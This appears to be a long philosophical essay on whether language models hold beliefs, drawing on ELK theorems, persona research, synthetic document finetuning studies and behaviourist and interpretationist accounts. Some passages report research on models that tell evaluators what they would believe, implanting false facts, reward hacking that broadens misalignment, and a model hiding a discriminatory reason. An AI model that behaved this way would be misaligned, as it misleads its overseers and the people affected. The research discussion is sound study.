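Developers wouldn't need to search for the model's own view if they could train it to report that view. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* examines whether such training is possible for questions whose answers people can't check. It defines a truthful answer as one that is true and an honest answer as the one the system considers most likely to be true. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report can therefore be honest without being truthful.

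The paper compares an honest system with what it calls an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer its evaluator would believe. Suppose an engineer trains a system to judge whether code is correct, using only code that the engineer can judge reliably. Both kinds of system give the same answers on this code, so they earn the same reward. They differ only when they later judge code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, because the simulator calls the code correct and the honest system does not if it has spotted the flaw.

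The paper proves two theorems about systems that are "robustly capable", meaning that they earn the highest reward available however circumstances change:

- If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that the system can learn, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable systems may produce a simulator.

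Both theorems assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that every question is about the value of one variable, and that the system isn't mistaken about what it observes. The first theorem, which holds for "almost all" environments, also assumes that the system's answers affect only its reward. Some of these assumptions make the developers' task easier than it would be in practice. If a system divided the world up differently from people, it might not even be clear what an honest answer to their questions would be.

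The second theorem depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, perhaps simpler ones, and nobody knows whether honesty is simpler than simulating an evaluator. The theorem shows that a simulator is possible but not how likely it is. It also doesn't rule out methods that use more than a model's behaviour, and the paper suggests using interpretability (reading a model's internals) to provide feedback.

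The theorems also don't show that a simulator has no beliefs. The paper represents a system's beliefs as a causal model of its environment, separate from its answers, and a simulator has such a model. The simulator may represent both that the code is flawed and that the engineer will think it correct. But the first theorem strengthens the doubt that *Are language models rational?* raises about human feedback. If the people rating answers make predictable mistakes, their ratings favour answers that match what they believe, so the ratings may not make truth the standard for the states that produce those answers.

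### Candidates for the believer

Even a state that had truth as its standard would need a believer to be a belief, and "the model" could refer to several things. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares the candidates and sets out five conditions that Chalmers uses to choose between them. Whatever people talk to when they use a chatbot should process their messages and produce the replies. It should last through the conversation and be a single unified system. Its apparent beliefs and desires should fit together, and it should really have the attitudes it appears to have. Chalmers calls the apparent beliefs and desires "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which leaves open whether they are genuine.

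The weights, together with the architecture that uses them, fail several of these conditions. They define an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies so much with context that no single set of beliefs describes it. The hardware is no better a candidate, because a data centre in New York may process one message in a conversation and one in Texas the next, and a single chip may handle many people's conversations at once.

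Another candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. Similarly, a website's shopping cart remains the same cart even if different servers store it at different times. But some services switch between models during a conversation, for example to send a hard question to a slower model that reasons at length. The user would then be talking to two different virtual instances without knowing it. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers therefore favours the thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. On this view, whatever believes that Paris is in France lasts as long as the conversation, even if the model changes.

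The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates. Beckmann and Butlin report his argument that only the transcript and the similar weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, which is too little for anything to persist as a person does. They reply that attention provides a much richer connection, because the model stores vectors for each token at every layer and later tokens draw on them. With 100 earlier tokens, Llama 3 70B has 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 of these connections available for the next token, each carrying 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin think this also favours the virtual instance over the thread, because a different model that takes over a conversation can't normally use the stored vectors and has to start again from the text.

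The number of connections doesn't settle the dispute, because a program could delete the stored vectors and recompute them from the transcript and the weights. Birch could therefore say that the vectors add nothing to the transcript and weights. The dispute then depends on whether a lasting believer's later states must come directly from its earlier ones, or whether it is enough for the same information to be available. For a dispositionalist, deleting and recomputing the vectors should make no difference, because the model would behave the same way.

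Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously two views on which the believer is a persona, either within one conversation or across a model's conversations. Earlier accounts treated personas as short-lived characters that a model plays, but more recent work suggests they have a stable basis inside the model. For example, a model trained further on insecure code can take on a broadly "evil" persona in unrelated conversations. Other studies have found directions in activation space that correspond to a persona's traits. Chalmers considers distinguishing believers by persona but doesn't favour it.

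Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take an interpretationist approach. They count a system as a believer if a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires would predict its behavior, provided that we don't divide the system too finely. Like Chalmers, they think the model as a whole fails this test. Murray Shanahan suggests there may be no single answer, because what a model's "I" refers to could vary with context.

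### Copies that share their reasoning

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) mainly studied whether beliefs predict what models do, but they also measured how far separate runs of a model agree. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 three kinds of uncertain case: whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases of each kind. The researchers then continued each piece five times, asking for a probability each time, which gave 750 answers per model for each kind of case.

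If the weights alone determined a model's credence, answers that followed the same reasoning would be no more alike than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case. The researchers measured this with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between pieces of reasoning / (variance between them + variance within them)

The ICC measures how much of the variation in answers to the same case is explained by shared reasoning, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). It was typically around 0.5, so shared reasoning explained about half.

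If all 25 answers about a patient lay between 0.70 and 0.74, the ICC could still be 0.5 although the model had practically one view, so an ICC of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of a model's view comes from the conversation. A second experiment gives a better idea of how much the copies had in common. Smolin and Wilder obtained three probability reports and 13 decisions, such as whether to accept a bet, from each piece of reasoning. They used the reports to predict the decisions and the decisions to predict the reports. Predictions were usually still informative when the evidence came from a different piece of reasoning about the same case, and they generally improved, sometimes by a lot, when it came from the same piece. So for these two models, much of what looks like belief is shared across conversations, and some of it is specific to one conversation.

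The shared reasoning is also text, and any reader might draw similar conclusions from it. A passage arguing that a patient's age and blood pressure point to kidney disease would probably lead most readers to give that diagnosis a high probability. One could test this by having a different model continue the reasoning. If its answers clustered around the same values, the opinion would seem to pass along with the transcript, as one would expect on the thread view. If they didn't, that would favour the virtual instance.

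### One conversation with several views

Lampinen and colleagues, who found that truth readings on a conversation's topic could reverse, also recorded how often Gemma 3's answers were correct:

| Questions about | No earlier conversation | After the conversation on consciousness | After the conversation on chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
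| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

These shifts matter for any attempt to define a model's credence from its answers. *Are language models rational?* proposes such a definition. Let a be the total probability that the model gives to all the ways of saying yes to the question "Is it the case that p?", and d the total for all the ways of saying no. Then

credence in p = a / (a + d)

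If "yes" and its equivalents have a probability of 0.7, "no" and its equivalents 0.1, and evasive replies 0.2, the credence is 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875. The paper restricts the definition to models that don't lie. But the probabilities depend on everything earlier in the conversation, so the formula gives the credence of a model in a context. Gemma's credences about chakras would probably be very different before and after the conversation about them.

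Lampinen and colleagues prefer to describe these changes as role-play rather than as changes in belief. Their main reason is the swing in Gemma's truth readings during the scripted argument between two models. If the believer is the thread, it changed its mind with every speech, which fits badly with Chalmers's condition that its beliefs be coherent. The persona view fits this case better, since there would be two believers, each with a steady opinion. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 than in the 27-billion one, and almost absent in the 4-billion one, which suggests that larger models adopt roles more fully.

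If Gemma is playing a role, it may or may not have beliefs apart from that role. Its steady answers on general facts could reflect its own beliefs, or they could be facts that both roles accept. The opposite-day experiment is a better test because the role required false answers about general facts. Gemma's accuracy on them fell to 11.8%, yet the probe trained on both ordinary and opposite-day questions still marked the correct answers as factual. The activations therefore still distinguished the correct answers while Gemma was giving wrong ones, which is the best evidence in these experiments for a view separate from the role. But the same probe's classifications followed the role in conversations about chakras or consciousness, so if Gemma has its own view on those subjects, this probe didn't detect it.

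## Whether single beliefs can exist in a distributed network

Gemma's consistent answers about general facts might reflect a view of its own, but a view need not divide into separate beliefs. People talk as if "Paris is in France" and "whales are mammals" were two beliefs, either of which someone could hold without the other. A language model does not store them separately, because the same weights help process every sentence. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that a network that stores everything this way contains no beliefs.

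### Three features of belief

They argue that if human memory works like certain neural networks, then nobody has ever believed anything. They take no position on whether it does. The argument depends on three features that beliefs have according to common sense.

A belief has meaningful content, and it has its effects because of that content. Someone who believes that snow in the mountains delays the train, and then learns that it is snowing there, will typically expect a delay.

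A belief also exists separately from other beliefs. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. He couldn't have had that belief without knowing what keys and refrigerators are, but given that background, he can gain or lose it without his other beliefs changing.

Finally, a belief has its own causal role. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either fact is enough to conclude that the butler is lying. People ordinarily assume that Clouseau reasoned from one, the other or both, and that there is normally a right answer about which.

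### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to classify propositions as true or false. The 16 training propositions included "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). Each was encoded as 16 binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for the rest of the proposition. The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network could also classify some propositions outside its training set, such as "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false).

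A network of this size has 68 connection weights and five biases (constants that units add to their totals), so all 16 propositions share 73 numbers. Older computer models of memory gave each proposition its own labelled node, which a programmer could delete without changing the rest, but Network A has no comparable part to delete.

They then trained Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no identifiable part of the difference corresponded to the new proposition. But this comparison is weaker than it looks, because networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even if they learn the same things. A better test would be to train the finished Network A on the new proposition and see what else changes.

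The argument then runs as follows:

1. Beliefs, as common sense conceives them, have meaningful content, exist separately and have separate causal roles.
2. In a network like A, each weight helps to store many propositions, and each answer depends on many weights.
3. So no part of the network is the belief that dogs have fur, and it makes no sense to ask whether that belief played a role in a particular answer.
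4. The many possible networks that store "Dogs have fur" also have nothing in common that a theory of networks could describe.
5. If the best theory of memory contains nothing sufficiently like beliefs, there are no beliefs, just as there is no caloric, the fluid that scientists once identified with heat.
6. So if human memory works like Network A, people have no beliefs.

The argument needs one fewer assumption when applied to language models. Network A is relevant to human psychology only if human memory resembles it. No such resemblance has to be assumed for a language model, because the model is itself the network whose beliefs are in question.

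Ramsey and colleagues admit that the comparison with caloric is a judgement call. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets they described exist. The philosopher William Lycan thinks that "belief" might similarly refer to a real inner state that common sense has largely misdescribed. Ramsey and colleagues reply that on such a generous view phlogiston would exist too, because we could say that it was oxygen all along. (Chemists once thought that burning things released phlogiston.)

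### Patterns, dispositions and storage

One reply is that beliefs should be sought in a network's activations rather than its weights. The same weights store every proposition, but each proposition produces its own pattern of activation. For example, "Dogs have fur" gives Network A's hidden units the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Paul Smolensky and Andy Clark both defended the view that such patterns, rather than single weights or units, carry a network's meaningful states. Clark added that networks with very different weights can sort their inputs into the same groups, which counts against the claim that such networks have nothing in common. The truth directions that researchers find in many different language models are similar evidence.

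Ramsey and colleagues answer that activation patterns are too short-lived to be beliefs. A person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials while rarely thinking about it. They add that a network has only one activation pattern at a time, while a person has countless beliefs at once. This second objection is much weaker for language models, which keep vectors for every token in a conversation and can use many of them together. But the first still applies, so if a model has lasting beliefs, they must depend on its weights.

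A lasting belief may be a disposition to produce a certain activation pattern, much as a dry sugar cube is disposed to dissolve in water. Ramsey and colleagues accept that these dispositions last but deny that they are separate, because the same weights produce all of them. They therefore see no way to say that Clouseau's belief about the train was active and his belief about the hotel was not.

Researchers can test which belief a model used by changing its activations, at least when the beliefs are active. When Schouten and colleagues shifted a model's activations for a premise towards "false", its truth readings for related hypotheses moved. A researcher could give a model Clouseau's evidence and then alter its activations for the sentence about the train. If the model stopped calling the butler a liar, it had been relying on the train evidence. If it still called him a liar, it might have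 been relying on the hotel evidence already, or have switched to it after the change. This test is harder when the model uses a fact from its weights that isn't in the prompt, because the researcher first has to find where the fact becomes active.

Dennett replies that beliefs never had to be stored separately. On his view, a system has whatever beliefs best make sense of its behaviour, however it stores information. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, by the philosopher Frances Egan, also defends a reading of common sense that the argument doesn't threaten. Egan compares beliefs with tables and chairs, which exist even if our best science doesn't refer to middle-sized objects. On either view, the argument's opening premise is false, and no discovery about a network's weights could show that it lacks beliefs.

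Dennett still has to explain how Henry can lose one belief and keep the rest. He can say that only Henry's behaviour involving the keys changes. Both sides can therefore accept a test of whether one belief can change while the others stay the same. This test doesn't depend on how beliefs are stored.

### Editing a fact

Researchers have tried to locate single facts in language models through causal tracing. They run a model on a text such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and record its activations. They run it again with the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" scrambled, so that it no longer answers "Paris". Then they restore the original activations one place at a time. If restoring them in one place makes the model answer "Paris" again, the activations there probably carried the fact. Model editing changes the model's weights, for example so that it answers "Rome" instead.

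If such edits changed one belief without affecting others, they would cast doubt on the claim that networks store nothing separately. Ramsey and colleagues concede that a hidden discrete encoding would seriously undermine their argument, though they think critics have to show that such an encoding is likely.

The evidence from tracing is fragile, because the place where activations carry a fact during a computation need not be where the weights store it. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* adds that replacing activations also overwrites information from earlier in the computation, which makes the usual methods poorly suited to locating facts that a model learns in later training. The paper instead proposes copying selected weights from the retrained model into the original one, which is closer to asking what distinguishes Network B from Network A.

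### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues compared editing with two other ways of changing what a model treats as true. They define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pre-training. They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts were of four kinds:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
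- earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- "egregious" errors, such as gravity following an inverse-cube law

The first method was prompting. Another AI model wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective set. The second was AlphaEdit, a recent editing technique. The third was synthetic document finetuning, which trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

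They measured depth in three ways. To test generality, they gave the model tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450 °F might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that stated the fact, or had a second model argue against the fact. To measure internal similarity, they used truth probes.

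For most facts, only document training did well on both generality and robustness. More reasoning didn't help the retrained models recover the truth. In tests on Qwen3-32B with six implanted facts, the model switched between the implanted claim and the true one during its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

AlphaEdit did badly throughout and often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest. This fits the claim that a network has no separate part for each belief. But the evidence is weak, because AlphaEdit replaces one short phrase with another, and these facts were detailed stories that Slocum and colleagues had to break into single sentences. When a sentence gave enough context to make sense alone, the edit tended to attach the new information to the surrounding words as well as to the subject.

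An ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted facts as true, and the facts they replaced as false, whether the facts were implanted by prompting or by training on documents. Prompted models often stopped affirming the facts under pressure, so a model can pass this test even if its internal state is rather shallow.

In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained probes to find any direction that separated true from false. They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. When the researchers implanted the facts by training the model on documents, the probes could not detect the false facts about events after the model's original training data ended, or three of the five about earlier events. They did detect the less plausible ones. But Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable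 difference needn't mean disbelief. One probe partly relied on features for hypothetical situations and for how "normal" a text was, and the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

The success of document training mainly challenges the claim that a network can't gain one belief at a time. It doesn't show that the new belief has its own place in the weights. The process also differs from how Henry learns, since he remembers where the keys are after being told once. A model keeps what it is told in a prompt only while the prompt is there, and lasting change with these methods typically took at least 2,000 documents.

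Researchers also have no independent way to check that any of this produced belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes this point about implanted facts in general. Researchers decide whether a model has accepted an implanted fact with much the same methods they would use for any other belief, so they can't assume that the implanting worked.

### Why basic facts resist

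Document training worked worst on egregious errors. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse-cube law used the law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the mistakes in a text that stated it. The best predictor of success was the probability the original model assigned to the false answer in a multiple-choice test. This probability explained nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures.

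The likely reason is that a basic fact, such as the law of gravity, has consequences for many others, while Dustin Johnson's choice of golf tour has far fewer. Under an inverse-square law, a planet's year grows with its distance from the Sun to the power of 1.5. Under an inverse-cube law, it would grow with the square of the distance. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, so if Earth's year stayed the same, Jupiter's would last 27 Earth years instead of 12. If a model's answers combine the inverse-cube law with Jupiter's real orbit, a critic can find the contradiction. Slocum and colleagues tried to address this by writing a detailed description of a world in which each false fact was true, but no description can cover every consequence.

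This resistance doesn't by itself show that models lack separate beliefs. A person would also find it hard to accept inverse-cube gravity while keeping everything else they know about the planets, and Ramsey and colleagues allow that beliefs depend on background. The inconsistent answers are a bigger problem for the view that models have separate beliefs, because they suggest that the model still had the old law as well as the new one, and that which one it used depended on the question.

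Models still took up all but the egregious facts when each training document opened with a warning that it was false. But when Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations whose instructions told it to pretend that the fact was true, it no longer acted as if it believed the fact once those instructions were removed. Training can therefore affect what a model says when pretending without changing its ordinary answers.

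### Later tests

In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026), Højmark and Scheurer of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, report a common problem. Their models could often state an implanted fact when asked, but didn't use it in relevant tasks. The models may never have believed the fact. But the problem also resembles a case that Ramsey and colleagues treat as ordinary, in which someone believes that the keys are in the refrigerator but keeps searching the bedroom. On the common-sense view, a belief can be active on one occasion and inactive on another. Højmark and Scheurer got better results by training on documents closer to the eventual task, which suggests that the models had learned the fact but weren't using it.

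Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for a way to switch beliefs on and off. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, with the relevant fact in a marked place before each document. They then put new facts in that place and asked simple questions about them. The original model used a new fact without citing the prompt in 9% of its answers. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The model went back to its usual answers when they removed the fact.

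The model also did not seem to mark the new facts as false internally. Sutradhar and Roger translated its mid-layer activations into words and measured how strongly words such as "wrong" and "mistaken" came up. These words came up about as strongly for a false fact in the marked place as for a true one, whereas in the original model they came up far more strongly for the false fact. Under repeated challenge, though, the model abandoned the facts more readily than models trained on a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes.

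They also checked what else document training changes. They asked models whether things were real or fictional, and compared the average probability of "real" for 24 real things with that for 24 fictional ones, including invented names such as the Ondari River. Models trained on documents about one false fact became worse at telling the two apart, while the model trained on many facts kept most of its ability. Slocum and colleagues had found that models sometimes brought up the implanted fact when answering only distantly related questions, though mixing in web pages and putting a special marker before each document reduced this. So document training changes more than the one belief it targets. Some of the damage may come from the method rather than from the way networks store facts, since it varied with how the researchers did the training.

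In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns next. They studied reward hacking, which here meant passing programming tests without solving the problem, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. Training a model to do this can make it misbehave in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that such hacking was acceptable largely prevented this wider misbehavior. They therefore trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards, the model defended this view in debates and applied it in related tasks.

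But when Jose and Stastny then trained it to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its average misalignment scores in separate training runs were between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. The original model didn't link reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, and documents that added this link did shape later training as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that document training can add a new association more easily than it can override an old one.

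That conclusion rests on one model and one training environment, and the implanted view was as much a value judgement as a belief about facts. The documents may also have strengthened the link between hacking and misbehaviour that they were meant to break. Still, the model passed behavioural tests of belief depth like those that Slocum and colleagues used, while the old association continued to affect what it learned. If the common-sense view that a belief has its own causal role is right, a test of whether one belief has replaced another has to examine what the model later learns as well as how it answers questions.

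## Beliefs attributed from behaviour alone

Jose and Stastny's retrained model defended its new view in debates and applied it to related tasks. People usually have about this much evidence when they say what someone else believes, and they don't examine that person's brain first. If such behaviour is also enough to attribute beliefs to models, a belief doesn't require the kind of internal state that truth probes are designed to detect.

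### Two invented models

A hypothetical language model, Ledger, marks every statement it reads as true or false in its activations and never gets one wrong. A probe can read these marks perfectly, but no later step in the computation uses them, and Ledger generates its text by a different, much worse method. It marks "The train to Paris leaves at nine" as true, yet tells travellers that the train leaves at noon and books their taxis for half past eleven.

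Another model, Patchwork, acts in every way like someone who believes that the train leaves at nine. It says so when asked, books taxis for half past eight, corrects a colleague who says noon, and looks for an announcement if the platform is still empty at five to nine. Inside Patchwork, separate mechanisms answer questions, book taxis and check timetables, and they share no state that marks "the train leaves at nine" as true.

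Most people would probably say that Patchwork believes the train leaves at nine and that Ledger doesn't. If that's right, an accurate truth representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for belief.

Ledger poses little problem for representationalism, which requires the inner state to play the right role. Herrmann and Levinstein would exclude Ledger too, because its marks fail their use standard. Patchwork is the harder case, and Herrmann and Levinstein grant that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation of truth.

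The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends the verdict on cases like Patchwork in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* (2025). He imagines an alien whose internal architecture is as different from ours as possible. It sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils, refuses to buy a pair except as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. He expects most of us to say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous.

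Another argument is practical. If we kept "belief" for creatures with our architecture and used "schmelief" for the same pattern in everyone else, we would need a third word for what the two have in common. Schwitzgebel thinks the third word would be the useful one, because we want to know what people believe so that we can tell how they will act, feel and reason.

A representationalist can reply that nothing like Patchwork would work for long. If the railway reschedules the train for ten, the mechanisms for questions, taxis and timetables all have to change. If they change together, Patchwork probably has some internal state that passes the new time to all of them, and that state looks like a representation. If they don't, Patchwork stops acting like a believer. This is a good reason to expect shared states in models that behave like believers, but it doesn't show that belief consists in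 having them.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block objected to purely behavioural views by describing an imaginary machine. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour and store them in the machine. Whatever someone types, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would talk as sensibly as a person, but Block held that it had the intelligence of a toaster and that its replies showed only the programmers' intelligence.

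Nobody could build a machine that stores every sensible conversation. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The example can still be used to test accounts of belief. If someone asks when the train leaves, the machine prints "nine", and it prints equally suitable lines about taxis and timetables. A view that counts only conversational behaviour therefore implies that the machine believes the train leaves at nine.

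A defender of the behavioural view can accept that a system would have beliefs even if it only looked up a stored reply for every possible conversation. Schwitzgebel notes that behaviourism and interpretationism even imply that a solid piece of balsa wood would have beliefs if it somehow always acted like a believer. A defender could instead add a condition on how a system produces its behaviour, for example that it must not store a separate reply for every possible conversation. Belief would then no longer depend on behaviour alone, but the condition is much weaker than requiring a truth representation. Language models meet it, because a model with eight billion weights can't store 10¹⁰⁰ separate replies.

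Block's machine is therefore a serious objection to the claim that belief consists in behaviour, but only a weak objection to using behaviour as evidence of belief. A system of realistic size that responds well in enough new situations can't be looking up all its answers. It could still have memorised answers to the questions a researcher asks, so tests of belief need questions unlike those it has seen.

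### Superficialism and consciousness

Schwitzgebel's own view is a form of dispositionalism. According to superficialism about belief, what someone believes depends entirely on facts near the surface, not on brain states or low-level architecture. On this view, beliefs are like personality traits. An extravert's brain explains their behaviour, but being an extravert consists in having a certain pattern of behaviour and feeling, so anyone with the same pattern would be just as extraverted.

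On Schwitzgebel's account, a believer is disposed to have certain conscious experiences and enter other mental states, as well as to behave in certain ways. For example, the believer would feel surprise if the belief turned out to be false, and would form new beliefs that follow from it. All these dispositions hold only if nothing interferes. For example, someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous may praise them, to be kind, to a friend who has just bought a pair.

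To show why experience matters, Schwitzgebel imagines someone who behaves as if dungarees were hideous but feels delight on seeing them. Most people would hesitate to say that this person believes dungarees are hideous. If the person had no experiences at all, intuitions would probably differ. Schwitzgebel concludes that a system without consciousness could be at most an in-between case of a believer, with an important part but not all of the usual pattern. Block's machine would presumably be such a case.

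This makes literal belief in language models depend on whether they are conscious, which Schwitzgebel doesn't expect researchers to agree on for a long time. The paper therefore introduces "belief*", pronounced "belief-star", for the pattern without the experiences. A model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if, roughly:

- it consistently says so when asked
- it often brings the fact up where it is relevant
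- it rarely denies the fact or claims not to know it
- it commonly draws the obvious conclusions from it
- all this stays fairly stable unless new evidence appears

By this test, Schwitzgebel thought that models in March 2025 had some beliefs* about common knowledge but that many of their statements expressed none. When asked which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that it was cobalt. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, so more of their statements presumably express beliefs* by the same test.

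The case for including consciousness in an account of belief is strongest for people, because we care what our friends feel as well as what they do. It is weaker for a model that books taxis, because its users mainly want to know when the taxi will come. Schwitzgebel does not strongly object to adopting a purely behavioural version of superficialism for such practical reasons.

### Belief as the best explanation

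As *AI Wellbeing* points out, versions of dispositionalism that leave out experience are close to interpretationism, because both make belief depend on what an observer could in principle see. Interpretationism also requires the beliefs to make rational sense of the behaviour. In Goldstein and Lederman's version, which Smolin and Wilder start from, a system has certain beliefs only if the hypothesis that it has them predicts its actions well enough.

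Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, say that such a hypothesis is good enough if it is sufficiently simple and makes accurate predictions about a wide range of situations, including ones that never arise. The hypothesis that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground fails this test because gravity is at least as simple an explanation and gives better predictions. Explaining why a person buys coffee by describing their cells would be far more complicated than saying that they want coffee, and would not improve the predictions enough to justify the added complexity. By this standard Block's machine has beliefs, since saying that it believes the train leaves at nine is enormously simpler than describing its table.

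Lederman and Mahowald apply the standard to GPT-4. They asked it to pick a historical figure and describe that person truthfully under an invented name. It described "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, helped lead the Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4 intended the name to stand for Robespierre, and this also predicts how it would answer further questions about Marion Starlight. They conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They present this as evidence, not proof, and say more work is needed on how reliably models do such things.

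Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, observes that if people wrote a chatbot's replies, we would assume they wanted to be cooperative and believed that their words were a cooperative response. One could try to explain the chatbot's replies with only that desire and that belief, and no beliefs about the topic, but this wouldn't predict what it says. To predict that it will give a departure time as "nine" rather than "noon", an observer also has to know which time it takes to be right.

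Wilder argues in a separate essay that predictability alone isn't enough to attribute beliefs to a system, because a system can be perfectly predictable and have no beliefs. It also isn't enough that some set of beliefs and desires fits the system's behaviour, since any behaviour fits some set if the beliefs and desires can be as strange as one likes. For example, Ledger could believe that trains leave at noon, or it could know the right time and want travellers to miss their trains. Wilder therefore thinks attributing beliefs requires a standard for what a rational agent would believe and do in the circumstances, even though neither people nor models fully meet it.

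Simon Goldstein argues that such beliefs can be real in a comment on a post by the Substack writer pauldfr. He compares them with tectonic plates, which he says exist if and only if they are part of the best theory of geology. On his view, beliefs likewise exist if they are part of the best theory of behaviour, even if the system contains no structured representations. Pauldfr replied that geologists infer plates as causes of what they observe. A representationalist would make the same objection in Patchwork's case, because the best explanation of its behaviour would mention a belief that corresponds to no single cause inside it. Goldstein would presumably answer that sciences often explain things well at a high level without describing each part underneath.

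### Whether models' behaviour is still too thin

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models mainly because they think there is too little behaviour to interpret and because a model has nothing to gain or lose from a bet. They wrote in 2024 that models output text, don't plan for the long term and have no clear preferences. But researchers can inspect a model's internals and reset it to the same state before each test, which they can't do with a person.

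The objection that a model's behaviour is too thin to support attributing beliefs is much weaker now that models work as agents, which take many steps towards a goal and use tools. When an agent has to repair a program, the files it opens, the changes it makes and the tests it runs next show what it takes the fault to be. Its beliefs can also have consequences for it in a limited sense, because the repair fails if it acts on a wrong belief about the fault. The agent doesn't need to be paid for this to hold, as long as its choices are directed at finishing the task.

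An agent that leaves a fault in a program may not believe there is one, or may have some aim other than repairing the program. Herrmann and Levinstein also want to detect deception and to check whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones. In their example, a model that conducts job interviews could reject a candidate because of race and give an acceptable reason instead. Observing more behaviour helps with this only if the model doesn't change its behaviour to avoid discovery, so detecting deception is still a reason for examining the internal representations of agents.

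Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that examining a model's internals isn't enough to establish belief either. Present probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance, which means treating a proposition as true for a practical purpose. A lawyer, for example, may accept a client's innocence in court without believing it. Both states can guide action, apply across subjects and be fairly coherent, so both can meet much of Herrmann and Levinstein's standard. According to Friedman and Duede, belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, whereas acceptance changes with the stakes. Researchers can tell the two apart by varying the evidence and the stakes separately and observing how the model behaves.

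Suppose an agent uses code in a demonstration without checking it, but tests the same code before running it in a hospital. This looks like acceptance rather than belief, although people also double-check things they believe when a mistake would be serious. Stronger evidence of acceptance would be the agent assigning a different probability to the code being safe when only the stakes had changed. A researcher could also take a probe's reading in both situations, but Friedman and Duede think designing suitable training data for the probe would be a research project in itself.

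### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder's main experiment, published in September 2026, tests whether beliefs predict what models do. It uses the same three kinds of uncertain case as their comparison of separate runs: kidney disease, Werewolf and social-science experiments. For each kind, they gave nine models 500 cases and asked for 16 separate outputs per case.

Three of the outputs express how likely something is, as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 are decisions. One of them simply asks, for example, whether to screen the patient. The rest present four problems in three ways each:

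| Framing | An example for the kidney cases |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 20% |
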